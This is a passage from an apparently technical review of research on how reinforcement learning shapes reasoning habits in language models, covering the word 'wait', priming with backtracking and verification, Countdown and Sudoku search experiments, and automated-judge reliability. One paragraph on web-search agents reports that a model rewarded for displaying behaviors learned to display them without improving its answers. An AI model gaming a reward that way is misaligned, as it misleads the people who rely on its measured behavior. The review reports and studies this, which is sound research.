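The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, a published run on Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and "wait" appeared four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the three runs that Kou and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math models, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait".

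The accuracy gains are less impressive than they look because prompts differed between runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 16.9%, 35.8% and 43.0% in three of the runs, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from it on the same benchmark by prompting it with only the question. Some of these models may therefore have needed little new ability to reach their final scores of 76% to 80%. This weakens the claim that models can learn a great deal without using the word "wait", but it doesn't affect the finding that zero-RL rarely introduces the word.

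The exception is a run that applied the General-Reasoner recipe to Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open a sentence that corrected an earlier step. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent, because Qwen3's pretraining included synthetic data and extra reasoning material. Their own GRPO run from the same base model briefly reached 0.08 per 1,000 tokens and ended at 0.03, so the recipe may matter too.

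The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from every training stage of its open model OLMo-3, so the change can be examined stage by stage. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, which continues next-token training on narrower data, the rate was 4.03. A panel of annotators judged 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 before it. The mid-training data included written reasoning traces. The timing is consistent with the traces causing these changes, but the rest of the data changed at that stage too.

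### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

If a model already uses the word, the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it does so depends on the training recipe. In the released zero-RL run on OLMo-3, the rate rose from 4.9 uses per 1,000 tokens to 17.0, then fell to about 12.4. A similar run on Xiaomi's MiMo-7B raised it from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe, without a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas the released run had reached 1.58 times at the same step. When OLMo-3 had first gone through supervised and preference tuning, reinforcement learning hardly changed the rate.

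Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues primed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it wrote none in about three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, so GRPO might have removed the word only by shortening responses, but a second run with a much higher limit removed it just as thoroughly. These uses of "wait" apparently weren't helping the model earn rewards, which is plausible because the researchers had added them to solutions that were already correct.

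The model's use of "wait" also changed in the released OLMo-3 run. On one problem, the base model wrote it 10 times and the final model 36 times. The base model used it to question a result, while the final model also used it in statements that correct nothing, such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1".

### The injected-error test

Kou and colleagues measured how well revision markers, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", still signal an error. They took the beginning of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error in it. The model continued both versions, and they checked whether a marker appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate is the share of continuations with a marker after an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share with a marker when there was no error.

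A model that writes "wait" everywhere gets a high hit rate without noticing anything. The sensitivity measure $d'$, borrowed from research on human perception, corrects for this:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If markers are equally common with and without an error, $d'$ is 0. A second measure, the criterion, is minus half the sum of the two $z$ values. It falls as the model writes markers more often overall, with or without an error.

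The results for "wait" alone in the released OLMo-3 run were:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

For the base model, $z$ is about −0.07 for hits and −0.85 for false alarms, and the difference gives the $d'$ of 0.77. After training, the model wrote "wait" more freely but also distinguished errors from correct steps better. With all markers included, $d'$ rose from 0.57 to 1.09. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection to errors, which makes the opposite result more convincing.

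This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve how a model evaluates steps, which is part of a search procedure, and not just how often it uses a phrase. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the training should most affect the judgment of when to keep an answer and when to revise it. Still, the test covers only one training run and only arithmetic errors. It also stops after two sentences, and a model could write "wait" after every error and then repeat the mistake. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning brought no comparable gain, with $d'$ going from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

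### Two tokens that bring out reasoning

A base model may be able to reason in a way that rarely appears in its output. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first two tokens of a response and had the model generate the rest, without changing its parameters. For OLMo-3-7B, the tokens were a period with a blank line, then "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained counterpart.

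They found these cues without using correct answers. They listed the model's 20 most likely openings, sampled 16 solutions to each of 30 problems after each opening, and kept the opening whose final answers agreed most. Length alone does not explain the gain. The cue lengthens OLMo-3's responses from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, but other openings produced text about twice as long as the cue did and scored below the model with no cue.

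Reinforcement learning made the same openings more likely. Over 300 GRPO steps, the probability of the cue rose from 14% to 65% in OLMo-3-7B and from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B. The trained and untrained models differed most in the first two tokens. After that, they assigned similar probabilities to the next token when given the same preceding text. When the untrained OLMo-3 continued an opening that the trained model had written, it reached the trained model's accuracy.

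The opening also affects how much the model checks its work. Phrases about checking appeared in 97% of OLMo-3's responses after the "Okay" cue and in 5% of those that began with "To". A model that starts with "Okay" more often will therefore check its work more often, even if nothing else has changed. This could account for part of the rise in "wait" during zero-RL, but not for the rise in $d'$, because the injected-error test supplies the beginning of the solution. The difference between two models can also be larger in the few places that follow a mistake, even when the average difference is small.

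Wang and colleagues also tested whether a cue's effect comes from the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in OLMo-3's mid-training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the mid-training. With "Chicken" as the second token, the model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. They changed only the data, so this cue's effect must have come from it.

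These results suggest that much of the effect of zero-RL on these two models is to make them use a way of working they already had more often. The results may not hold for other models. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B among the openings they tried, and OLMo-3 may be unusually responsive because its training data repeatedly pairs the same few openings with reasoning. The further training stages that zero-RL omits may also add abilities that no opening would bring out.

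### A word, a behavior and a search procedure

People debating the "aha moment" often conflate three things that can each occur without the others. The first is a word such as "wait", which a program can count. The second is a behavior such as verification, which a reader can recognize in the text however it is worded. The third is a search procedure, a process that produces the text and in which the result of one attempt determines the next.

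Liu and colleagues report a response that appears to be a small search, though they don't present it as one. A model had to find the largest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. It started with 496, the largest multiple of 4, rejected it because 3 does not divide it, then moved down to 492 and stopped. GPT-4o-mini labeled this as self-reflection. Liu and colleagues count the label as a mistake because the response does not re-examine its reasoning, which is fair under their definition. But even without reflection or the word "wait", the response proposes a candidate, tests it and moves to the next when the test fails.

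Mistral-Small-24B also shows verification and backtracking with little use of the word "wait". *SimpleRL-Zoo* used GPT-4o to identify these behaviors and found that they rose to about half of the model's responses, yet Kou and colleagues found only seven instances of "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from it. Some were in garbled text, and the few genuine ones came after the final answer. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model in *Logic-RL* also corrected itself without the human-sounding tone of R1-Zero. The paper did find that tone in models fine-tuned on R1's outputs, so a model can pick it up by imitation. Those models open sentences with "Wait", "Hmm" and "Okay", where ordinary instruction-tuned models prefer "First" or "According".

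The models in the 17 runs without "wait" may still have learned to search, whether by using different wording, listing attempts without comment, or searching internally. Kou and colleagues say that they measured the form and not the behavior. Their runs were also all on mathematics, where a model can often apply a known method, so they are even weaker evidence about Countdown, where it is harder to avoid trying candidates. A model can also write "wait" or check its work without searching. One that writes "wait" 36 times may be restating things it already knew, and one that checks its final answer and always accepts it has verified without searching.

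### When automated judges get the trend wrong

Because behaviors have no fixed wording, researchers usually have another language model label them. They often use Cohen's kappa to report how well these labels match human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 0.71 on 60 responses for whether a response contains backtracking, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report 0.79 for their strategy shifts. Agreement is lower on vaguer questions. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), it was 0.88 for grading final answers but only about 0.5 for rating categories of reasoning steps.

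Agreement between two automated methods is weaker evidence. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that different judges and a keyword search gave the same label to more than 85% of steps. But two methods that each flagged 5% of steps at random would agree on about 90% of all steps, because both would leave most steps unflagged.

Even good agreement with humans does not guarantee a correct trend. Kou and colleagues had ten annotators agree on labels for 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and a late zero-RL checkpoint. The annotators did not know which model had produced each sentence. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that revise something.

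| Labeled by | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revision became much more common according to the human panel but halved according to the Qwen judge, although the judge's kappa with the panel was 0.64. That kappa covers both checkpoints, and most of the judge's errors were on one of them, where it mistakenly labeled sentences as revisions. The estimates are rough because they come from only 60 sentences (the range for the 15.9% figure is 4.4% to 36.0%).

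This matters for every study that compares labeled behavior before and after training. Reinforcement learning changes a model's style as well as its reasoning, and a judge may label one style less accurately than the other. The large increases that GPT-4o found in *SimpleRL-Zoo* may well be real, since GPT-4o is a stronger judge than a 7-billion-parameter model. Confirming them would require human labels for outputs from both before and after training, because a judge could agree closely with humans on the trained model's outputs and still mislabel the base model's.

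## Experiments that change a model's habits before reinforcement learning

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (March 2025), Gandhi and colleagues tested whether a model's early habits cause its later improvement by adding habits to the starting models and repeating the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. They concluded that habits such as backtracking and verification are a cause of improvement. Other groups have since changed the habits of small models in other ways and on other tasks, which helps show how far this conclusion depends on one puzzle and two models.

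### The same training on Qwen and Llama

Gandhi and colleagues set out to explain why one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved more from reinforcement learning than another of the same size, Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both with PPO for 250 steps on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, sampling four rollouts per puzzle. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correct format 0.1. Both models began with low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy climbed. It ended at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

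The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, count four behaviors in the responses: backtracking, verification, subgoal setting (picking an intermediate result to aim for) and backward chaining (working back from the target to the given numbers). In the puzzle with target 32, noticing that 32 = 8 × 4 is backward chaining, and deciding to make 8 from the other numbers is subgoal setting.

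Qwen's accuracy rose together with its backtracking and verification, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Before training, Qwen already showed all four behaviors more often than Llama, and more often even than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times as large and still rarely backtracked. Pretraining data therefore probably matters more for these habits than model size.

This comparison alone is weak evidence about what causes the gap, because the two model families differ in many ways besides these habits. The gap also depends on the setup. When Qiu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models, Llama ended ahead of Qwen.

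### Adding the habits to Llama

To test the habits directly, Gandhi and colleagues primed both models before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, write solutions to 1,200 Countdown puzzles using only the behaviors they specified. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of these solutions for five passes, then applied the same PPO training as before. One dataset contained backtracking alone, three combined it with one other behavior, and one contained all four.

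Priming with backtracking brought large gains for both models, and the primed Llama matched or exceeded the unprimed Qwen. Since all these datasets included backtracking, the experiment doesn't show whether verification or subgoals would have helped without it.

A primed model also writes more, so the gain could have come from the extra tokens. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with two more datasets, one with an empty reasoning section and one with placeholder tokens matching the length of the real solutions. Llama ended at roughly 30% to 35% after training on either dataset, about the same as without priming. Qwen stopped using the four behaviors after training on empty reasoning. These controls rule out length and practice with the answer format as explanations for the gain. But neither dataset contained any reasoning, so the results don't show whether ordinary step-by-step solutions would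 have worked as well as search.

Llama might also have improved by copying Claude's correct answers. But it did just as well after priming on another dataset, in which the solutions showed all four behaviors but ended in wrong answers. A solution with six failed combinations, each correctly rejected, demonstrates search nearly as well as one that reaches the target on the seventh. The test shows that the correctness of final answers matters little in priming, but not that arithmetic errors or false checks would be harmless.

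### Habits from ordinary mathematical text

Priming on Countdown puzzles could have taught Llama tricks specific to Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues turned to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They had Qwen2.5-32B look for the four behaviors in 200,000 documents and found that backtracking and verification were uncommon even in these. They then built two training sets from the collection, one rich in the behaviors and one with very little of them. The same model rewrote each document in both sets as a question, a train of thought and an answer. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, which is very little for pretraining.

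After continued pretraining on the rich set, Llama matched Qwen's improvement on Countdown. After training on the poor set, it improved little and behaved much like the original Llama. This is the strongest comparison in the study because both sets came from the same source and the same rewriter, and the poor set still contained worked mathematics. So neither the objection to the placeholder control nor the worry about Countdown tricks applies to it.

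Some differences between the sets remain. Pages where people check their work and change approach may cover harder problems than other pages. The researchers also told the rewriter to include these behaviors in the rich set, so the rewriter, a stronger model, may have added reasoning that the original pages lacked.

Mistakes by the automated judges matter less in this study than in studies that only compare behavior before and after training. A program checks the arithmetic, so the accuracy gap between a primed and an unprimed model doesn't depend on any judge. If Qwen2.5-32B sorted some documents into the wrong set, the sets would probably have been more alike and the effect smaller. The judges' labels matter more for claims about which behaviors reinforcement learning kept.

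### Which habits survive training

When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less frequent. But each of the last two persisted when the priming paired it only with backtracking. A habit may therefore disappear during training because other habits make it redundant, rather than because it is useless.

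Late in training, the unprimed Qwen stopped writing remarks and only listed attempts. It still had to compare each result with the target to stop at the right one, so the remarks may help a model learn the procedure and become unnecessary once it has.

Plain enumeration could account for much of Qwen's final score. A three-number puzzle has 12 × 4 = 48 search paths. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, which is enough for about 50 attempts if each takes 20 tokens. A model that never repeated an attempt could solve every three-number puzzle without any heuristic. On four-number puzzles with, say, three winning paths among 1,152, it would succeed about 12% of the time. Half the puzzles had three numbers and half had four, so its average would be about 56%.

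This rough estimate shows that 60% on this mix of puzzles is compatible with a very simple search, in which the model uses a failed attempt only as a reason to try something else. It doesn't show that Qwen worked that way. The priming results are good evidence that generating and checking candidates in writing helps a small model. They are much weaker evidence about whether it learns to use the size or direction of a miss to pick a better next attempt.

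### Priming without a stronger teacher

Claude wrote the priming data for Llama, so the improvement could partly reflect knowledge passed on from a stronger model. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, avoided this by adding behaviors to existing solutions according to fixed rules. Their main task was iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems in which each quantity depends on others. They added three behaviors:

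- trying to compute a quantity too early, writing that it isn't solvable yet and going back
- gathering the relevant information before a step
- splitting a long calculation into parts

They fine-tuned models on 2,000 solutions with or without these additions and then applied GRPO. The table shows percent accuracy before and after GRPO on problems like those used in training.

| Model | Plain solutions | Solutions with added behaviors |
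|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.2 → 46.2 | 44.8 → 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0 → 57.2 | 59.2 → 89.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.6 → 31.0 | 40.4 → 64.6 |

Here the comparison group had learned from coherent, correct solutions to the same problems, yet it gained far less from reinforcement learning. On a second set of arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 2.2% accuracy after training on solutions with the added behaviors and at 13.6% after training on plain solutions. After GRPO, the first model reached 55.2% and the second 37.8%, so accuracy before reinforcement learning is a poor guide to accuracy afterwards.

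The frequency of the first two behaviors made little difference as long as they appeared at all. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning adjusts how often a habit occurs by itself once it has some examples.

The results are weaker evidence about search than about habits in general. A model can solve an iGSM problem by computing the quantities in the right order, without trial and error. Splitting long calculations, which Cen and colleagues added at every step, mostly makes the arithmetic easier. When they added one behavior at a time, each helped Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Llama-3.2-1B then gained only marginally from reinforcement learning.

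Examples from a stronger model can lead to worse results. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, trained models to write a plan that splits a question into parts, then look up documents to answer it. They compared 4,500 example solutions from a trained 3-billion-parameter model with 4,500 from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, keeping only correct solutions from each. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, three models scored on average 1.4 percentage points higher with the small model's examples than with the large model's. With the large model's examples, training collapsed in several runs on two of the three.

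Qian and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could not reliably reproduce the large model's style of reasoning. Their reward gave some credit for the plan and the format even when the answer was entirely wrong, so they did not use pure outcome reinforcement learning. Even so, their result and that of Cen and colleagues make it unlikely that Llama needed a teacher as strong as Claude to improve on Countdown.

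### How much backtracking, and what else works

The useful amount of backtracking depends on the task. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* varied the number of backtracks in the priming examples for three models from the Qwen and Llama families. On Countdown with four to six numbers, examples with one backtrack gave the best results for all three models. On hard Sudoku puzzles with 30 to 60 empty cells, the models needed examples with five or ten backtracks. Reinforcement learning without priming failed on Sudoku, and the reward stayed at about 0.1. On Arc 1D, the easiest of the three tasks, backtracking in the examples generally lowered performance.

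One would expect this pattern if the models actually use backtracking to search, because harder puzzles have more dead ends, while on easy ones going straight to the answer is quicker. A general boost from "thoughtful" language would not explain why the best number of backtracks differs between Countdown and Sudoku.

Some behaviors other than the four that Gandhi and colleagues chose also work. In *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had small models attempt problems and asked DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, to analyze their failures. DeepSeek-V3 produced 25 reasoning patterns from these failures and wrote example solutions that followed those patterns. The researchers compared these examples with others written to show the four behaviors, ordinary step-by-step solutions by DeepSeek-V3, and flawless solutions generated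 by a program.

Averaged over three repetitions, the 25 patterns led to the best results on knights-and-knaves puzzles after reinforcement learning. The four behaviors and the ordinary solutions also led to large gains. The flawless solutions did not, although every step in them was correct. The results on iGSM were similar, except that the four behaviors did slightly better than the 25 patterns for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Yao and colleagues suspect that this model was too small to learn so many patterns.

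Together with the wrong-answer experiment on Countdown, this suggests that correctness is a poor measure of how useful an example is for priming. Examples from a program that always takes the right step don't include recovery from mistakes. The success of the ordinary solutions complicates the account given by Gandhi and colleagues, because nobody had asked DeepSeek-V3 to include particular behaviors in them. It may have included some anyway, or a variety of sensible approaches may be enough for reinforcement learning to select from.

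*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of priming examples on Countdown. In one, several characters question and contradict each other, while the other solves the same problems in monologue. Both kinds reached correct answers, so the monologues are the kind of control that the placeholder experiment lacked.

| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogue priming | Accuracy after monologue priming |
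|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure itself causes the improvement. But the dialogues may also contain more rejected proposals and more checks, and the comparison can't separate their effects from that of the conversational structure. In the unprimed run, conversational behavior and backtracking increased together.

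That unprimed run closely reproduced Qwen's result, reaching about 58% by step 250. It eventually caught up with the dialogue-primed model, so priming helped Qwen learn faster but didn't raise its final score. Shifts of perspective became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model found answers with fewer of them. Gandhi and colleagues saw a similar late change, when Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts.

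### Agents that search the web

*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) extended priming to agents that answer questions by searching the web. Searching for documents differs from searching through candidate solutions, but the two overlap when an agent sees that a query has failed and uses the results to write a better one.

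Researchers looked for useful habits by comparing how Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-1.7B handled 500 questions that only Gemini answered correctly. They identified four: checking information against several sources, judging how reliable a source is, adapting queries to earlier results, and correcting mistakes. They then primed Qwen3-1.7B on records of Gemini's searches and trained it with GRPO. The table gives the average score in percent on three web benchmarks.

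| Priming examples | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Correct answers | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviors | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four behaviors, only correct answers | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four behaviors, only wrong answers | 9.3 | 23.5 |

The last two rows repeat the wrong-answer result from Countdown on a very different task. But the advantage over ordinary correct examples is only two to four points, and some of it may be noise. The mixed dataset in the third row scored about a point below both of its parts. The examples with all four behaviors also averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for those chosen for correct answers. Jin and colleagues kept the total number of steps equal but did not control for the length of each example, so their agent may have learned mainly to search for longer.

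Direct reinforcement learning did not create these habits. The share of attempts in which the unprimed model corrected a mistake fell from 39.7% to 11.2%, and the share in which it judged a source's reliability fell from 18.1% to 9.8%.

Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the behaviors themselves, adding 0.1 points for each one that appeared. Error correction rose to 86.5% of attempts, but on GAIA, one of the three benchmarks, the model scored 7.8%, compared with 16.3% for the model rewarded only for its answers. A model can evidently learn to display a behavior that does little to improve its answers. This is a good reason to reward only final answers in experiments on learned search, and to distrust counts of a behavior that the training rewards.

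### Setting the starting probability

Gandhi and colleagues explain their results by arguing that outcome reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that already appears in successful rollouts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this mechanism in a much simpler setting, where the target behavior was writing a particular movie quotation. For each model, they used fine-tuning to make the quotation more likely or to suppress it, then trained with a reward for writing it exactly. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

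| Model | Probability raised first | Unchanged model | Probability suppressed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Within each row, the model and the reward are the same, so the large differences must come from the fine-tuning. A larger model still fails if it never writes the quotation, as the Qwen3-8B row shows. Qwen2-7B started at 3.52%, made no progress for about 40 steps, and then learned it almost perfectly.

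Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0.$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. There are 67 pairs that make the first factor zero and 51 that make the second zero, with (0, 0) in both groups, so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this answer in 3.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 10.2% after it. When fine-tuning first raised the starting rate to 26.6%, reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.9%.

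A low starting probability only partly explains this result. The unchanged model started at about the same success rate on the problem as Qwen2-7B did on the quotation, yet it learned far less. At 3.9%, about 27% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one correct answer, so the model had some signal to learn from. Each correct solution may have been less useful for producing the next because correct solutions can differ, whereas every successful quotation consists of the same words.

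The reward also matters. When a language model grader gave partial credit for five steps in the solution, the unchanged model rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. A low starting probability is therefore an obstacle mainly when the reward covers only final answers. Partial credit did not restore the right answer in a model from which Clay and colleagues had removed it, although that model's average reward rose to about 0.6 as it recovered intermediate steps.

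They also trained models with random rewards. On 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved, but OLMo 3's accuracy on school word problems fell from 86% to about 32%. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards reinforce whatever a model already does most, which helps only if its most common behavior is usually right. Some improvement in a Qwen model may therefore be poor evidence of what the reward taught it.

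These experiments change a quotation and a single answer rather than a search habit. They clearly support the proposed mechanism but don't show that a model needs more backtracking.

### Necessity, sufficiency and transfer

A model can improve or acquire new habits without priming. The unprimed Llama still reached about 30% on Countdown, and in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, verification and backtracking became common in Mistral-Small-24B without priming. Gandhi and colleagues call the initial habits necessary, which is too strong if it means that a model needs priming to do either.

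There is better support for the more limited claim that, if the reward covers only final answers, a useful habit has to appear in at least a few successful rollouts before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. How rare the habit can be depends on the task and the number of rollouts, and a formula describes how quickly it then spreads. A model with little skill can find answers by chance on Countdown, so missing habits may only slow it down, but this almost never happens on hard Sudoku. Habits can also depend on each other. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B learned to plan if it had first learned to summarize what it found, but training in the opposite order collapsed.

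Adding backtracking alone changed the outcome for Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, but Llama-3.2-1B on iGSM needed several behaviors together. An added habit must also help with the task, or reinforcement learning may remove it, as it removed the "Wait" habit that Kou and colleagues had primed.

Habits can carry over to problems outside the priming data. The clearest case is Llama, which learned them from general mathematical text and used them on Countdown. On iGSM problems longer than any in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 83.0% with the added behaviors and 36.4% with plain solutions. Kim and colleagues also primed models on dialogues about Countdown, then trained them to tell true political headlines from fabricated ones. These models learned faster than unprimed ones, but the comparison had no monologue-primed group, so any kind of priming might have had the same effect.

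Nearly all of these models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, although Qian and colleagues used models of up to 14 billion. Larger models that have already trained on reasoning traces probably don't have the shortage of backtracking and verification that limited Llama. A shortage of rarer strategies could still limit them on problems they almost never solve. The experimenters also didn't choose the pretraining data for any of these models, so ruling out earlier exposure to a habit requires training a model from scratch.

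## Experiments that control all the training data

Alibaba has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code it used to pretrain its Qwen models, so outsiders cannot tell how many worked searches the models have seen. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) call relying on such models a major confounder in research on reinforcement learning. Pretraining a small model from scratch removes this uncertainty because the experimenters choose or write every document. They can count how often a habit appears, change that number and repeat the experiment.

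Controlling all the training data makes these experiments less realistic. Most of the models have fewer than 300 million parameters, and some cannot process English text. The Countdown model of Qin and colleagues has a vocabulary of 74 tokens and was trained only on Countdown. Failures are especially hard to generalize to larger models, because a narrow training set can lack a skill completely, whereas a large collection of web text contains at least a few examples of most skills.

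### Search as training text

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues introduced training on written search traces for Countdown in *Stream of Search*. They ran twelve kinds of hand-written search procedure on 500,000 puzzles, recorded everything the procedures tried, and trained a model to generate similar traces. Only 57% of the recorded searches reached the target. They trained a second model on just the correct steps for the same puzzles. The first model solved 51% of new puzzles and the second 26%, although the second was trained on 75% more correct solutions.

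Further training changed how the first model searched. One method repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own successful searches, and the other used reinforcement learning to reward correct, short searches. Each added five or six percentage points to its accuracy. Both also led the model to explore more of the branches that one heuristic favors, where the sum of the numbers is close to a factor of the target. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training puzzles on which the recorded search had failed, and about 4% of the puzzles that none of the twelve hand-written procedures could solve. The 4% is better evidence of a new ability, because another of the procedures might have solved many puzzles in the first set.

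The comparison between 51% and 26% doesn't control for computation. A written search can run to thousands of tokens, while a bare solution takes a few lines, so the searching model used far more computation per puzzle. The model that wrote only solutions could have used the same computation to make many separate attempts.

### Searching compared with trying again

Qin and colleagues made that fairer comparison. They trained a backtracking model on traces of depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. They trained a direct model on the same traces with every failed branch removed. The Countdown models had 17 million parameters and the Sudoku models 38 million. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model made many short attempts and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct.

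Qin and colleagues matched the two by the number of arithmetic operations, which is stricter than matching the number of tokens. Each new token attends to all earlier ones, so attention computation grows with the square of the sequence length. One sequence of 4,096 tokens needs about 16 times as much attention computation as 16 sequences of 256 tokens.

With equal computation, the direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Part of the reason is the quality of the depth-first search that the backtracking model was trained to copy. That search solves only 57% of the Countdown puzzles, and the backtracking model made mistakes on much the same puzzles. Enlarging the model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. The direct model, which wasn't trained on any search order, found most of its solutions within ten attempts and improved with size.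 On Sudoku, the search solves about 97% of puzzles, so the backtracking model had more to learn from it, and larger versions of that model did better.

The games also differ in depth. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three moves, while these Sudoku puzzles have 50 to 60 empty cells. To test whether depth matters, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown puzzles together, so that the player had to reach one target with four numbers and then a second with another four. The direct model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. Making Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells reduced the backtracking model's lead, though clearly only at 38 million parameters. The pattern agrees with *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, in which released models needed more backtracking in their priming examples for Sudoku than for Countdown.

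This makes it harder to interpret the many experiments that use small Countdown puzzles to study search. The direct model writes out no search. A separate program checks its answers, and no attempt uses earlier failures. If good guesses and retries beat a systematic search on these puzzles, a model that improves on them may have learned to guess better rather than to search. Puzzles with more moves are a better test of search.

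### How reward changed the taught search

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, using the puzzles from the first stage. Before GRPO, the backtracking model solved 51% of 200 test puzzles with its full token allowance. Afterwards, it solved nearly 70%, well above the 57% of training puzzles solved by the depth-first procedure it had learned from. The sampling error with 200 test puzzles is only about three percentage points.

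The model could not have done this by copying its teacher more accurately. The depth-first procedure discards a branch when the sum of its remaining numbers is too far from the target, and sometimes that branch contains the solution. A perfect copy would miss the same solutions. Qin and colleagues also compared which puzzles the model and the procedure solved after a given number of wrong endings, and the overlap fell after GRPO. The overlap would fall somewhat for any model that solves more puzzles, and this measure does not identify the new strategy. But the lower overlap and higher accuracy together are good evidence that rewarding correct answers can change a model's search procedure, as well as make the model use it more often.

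GRPO raised the direct model's single-attempt accuracy to 42.5%, but the puzzles it now solved in one attempt were ones it could already solve within 64. Its attempts also became more alike, so extra attempts helped less. The same algorithm and reward had therefore improved one model's search and made the other's guesses more reliable. Neither model had seen any text besides its training traces, so the difference must come from those traces.

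### Which habit the reward amplifies

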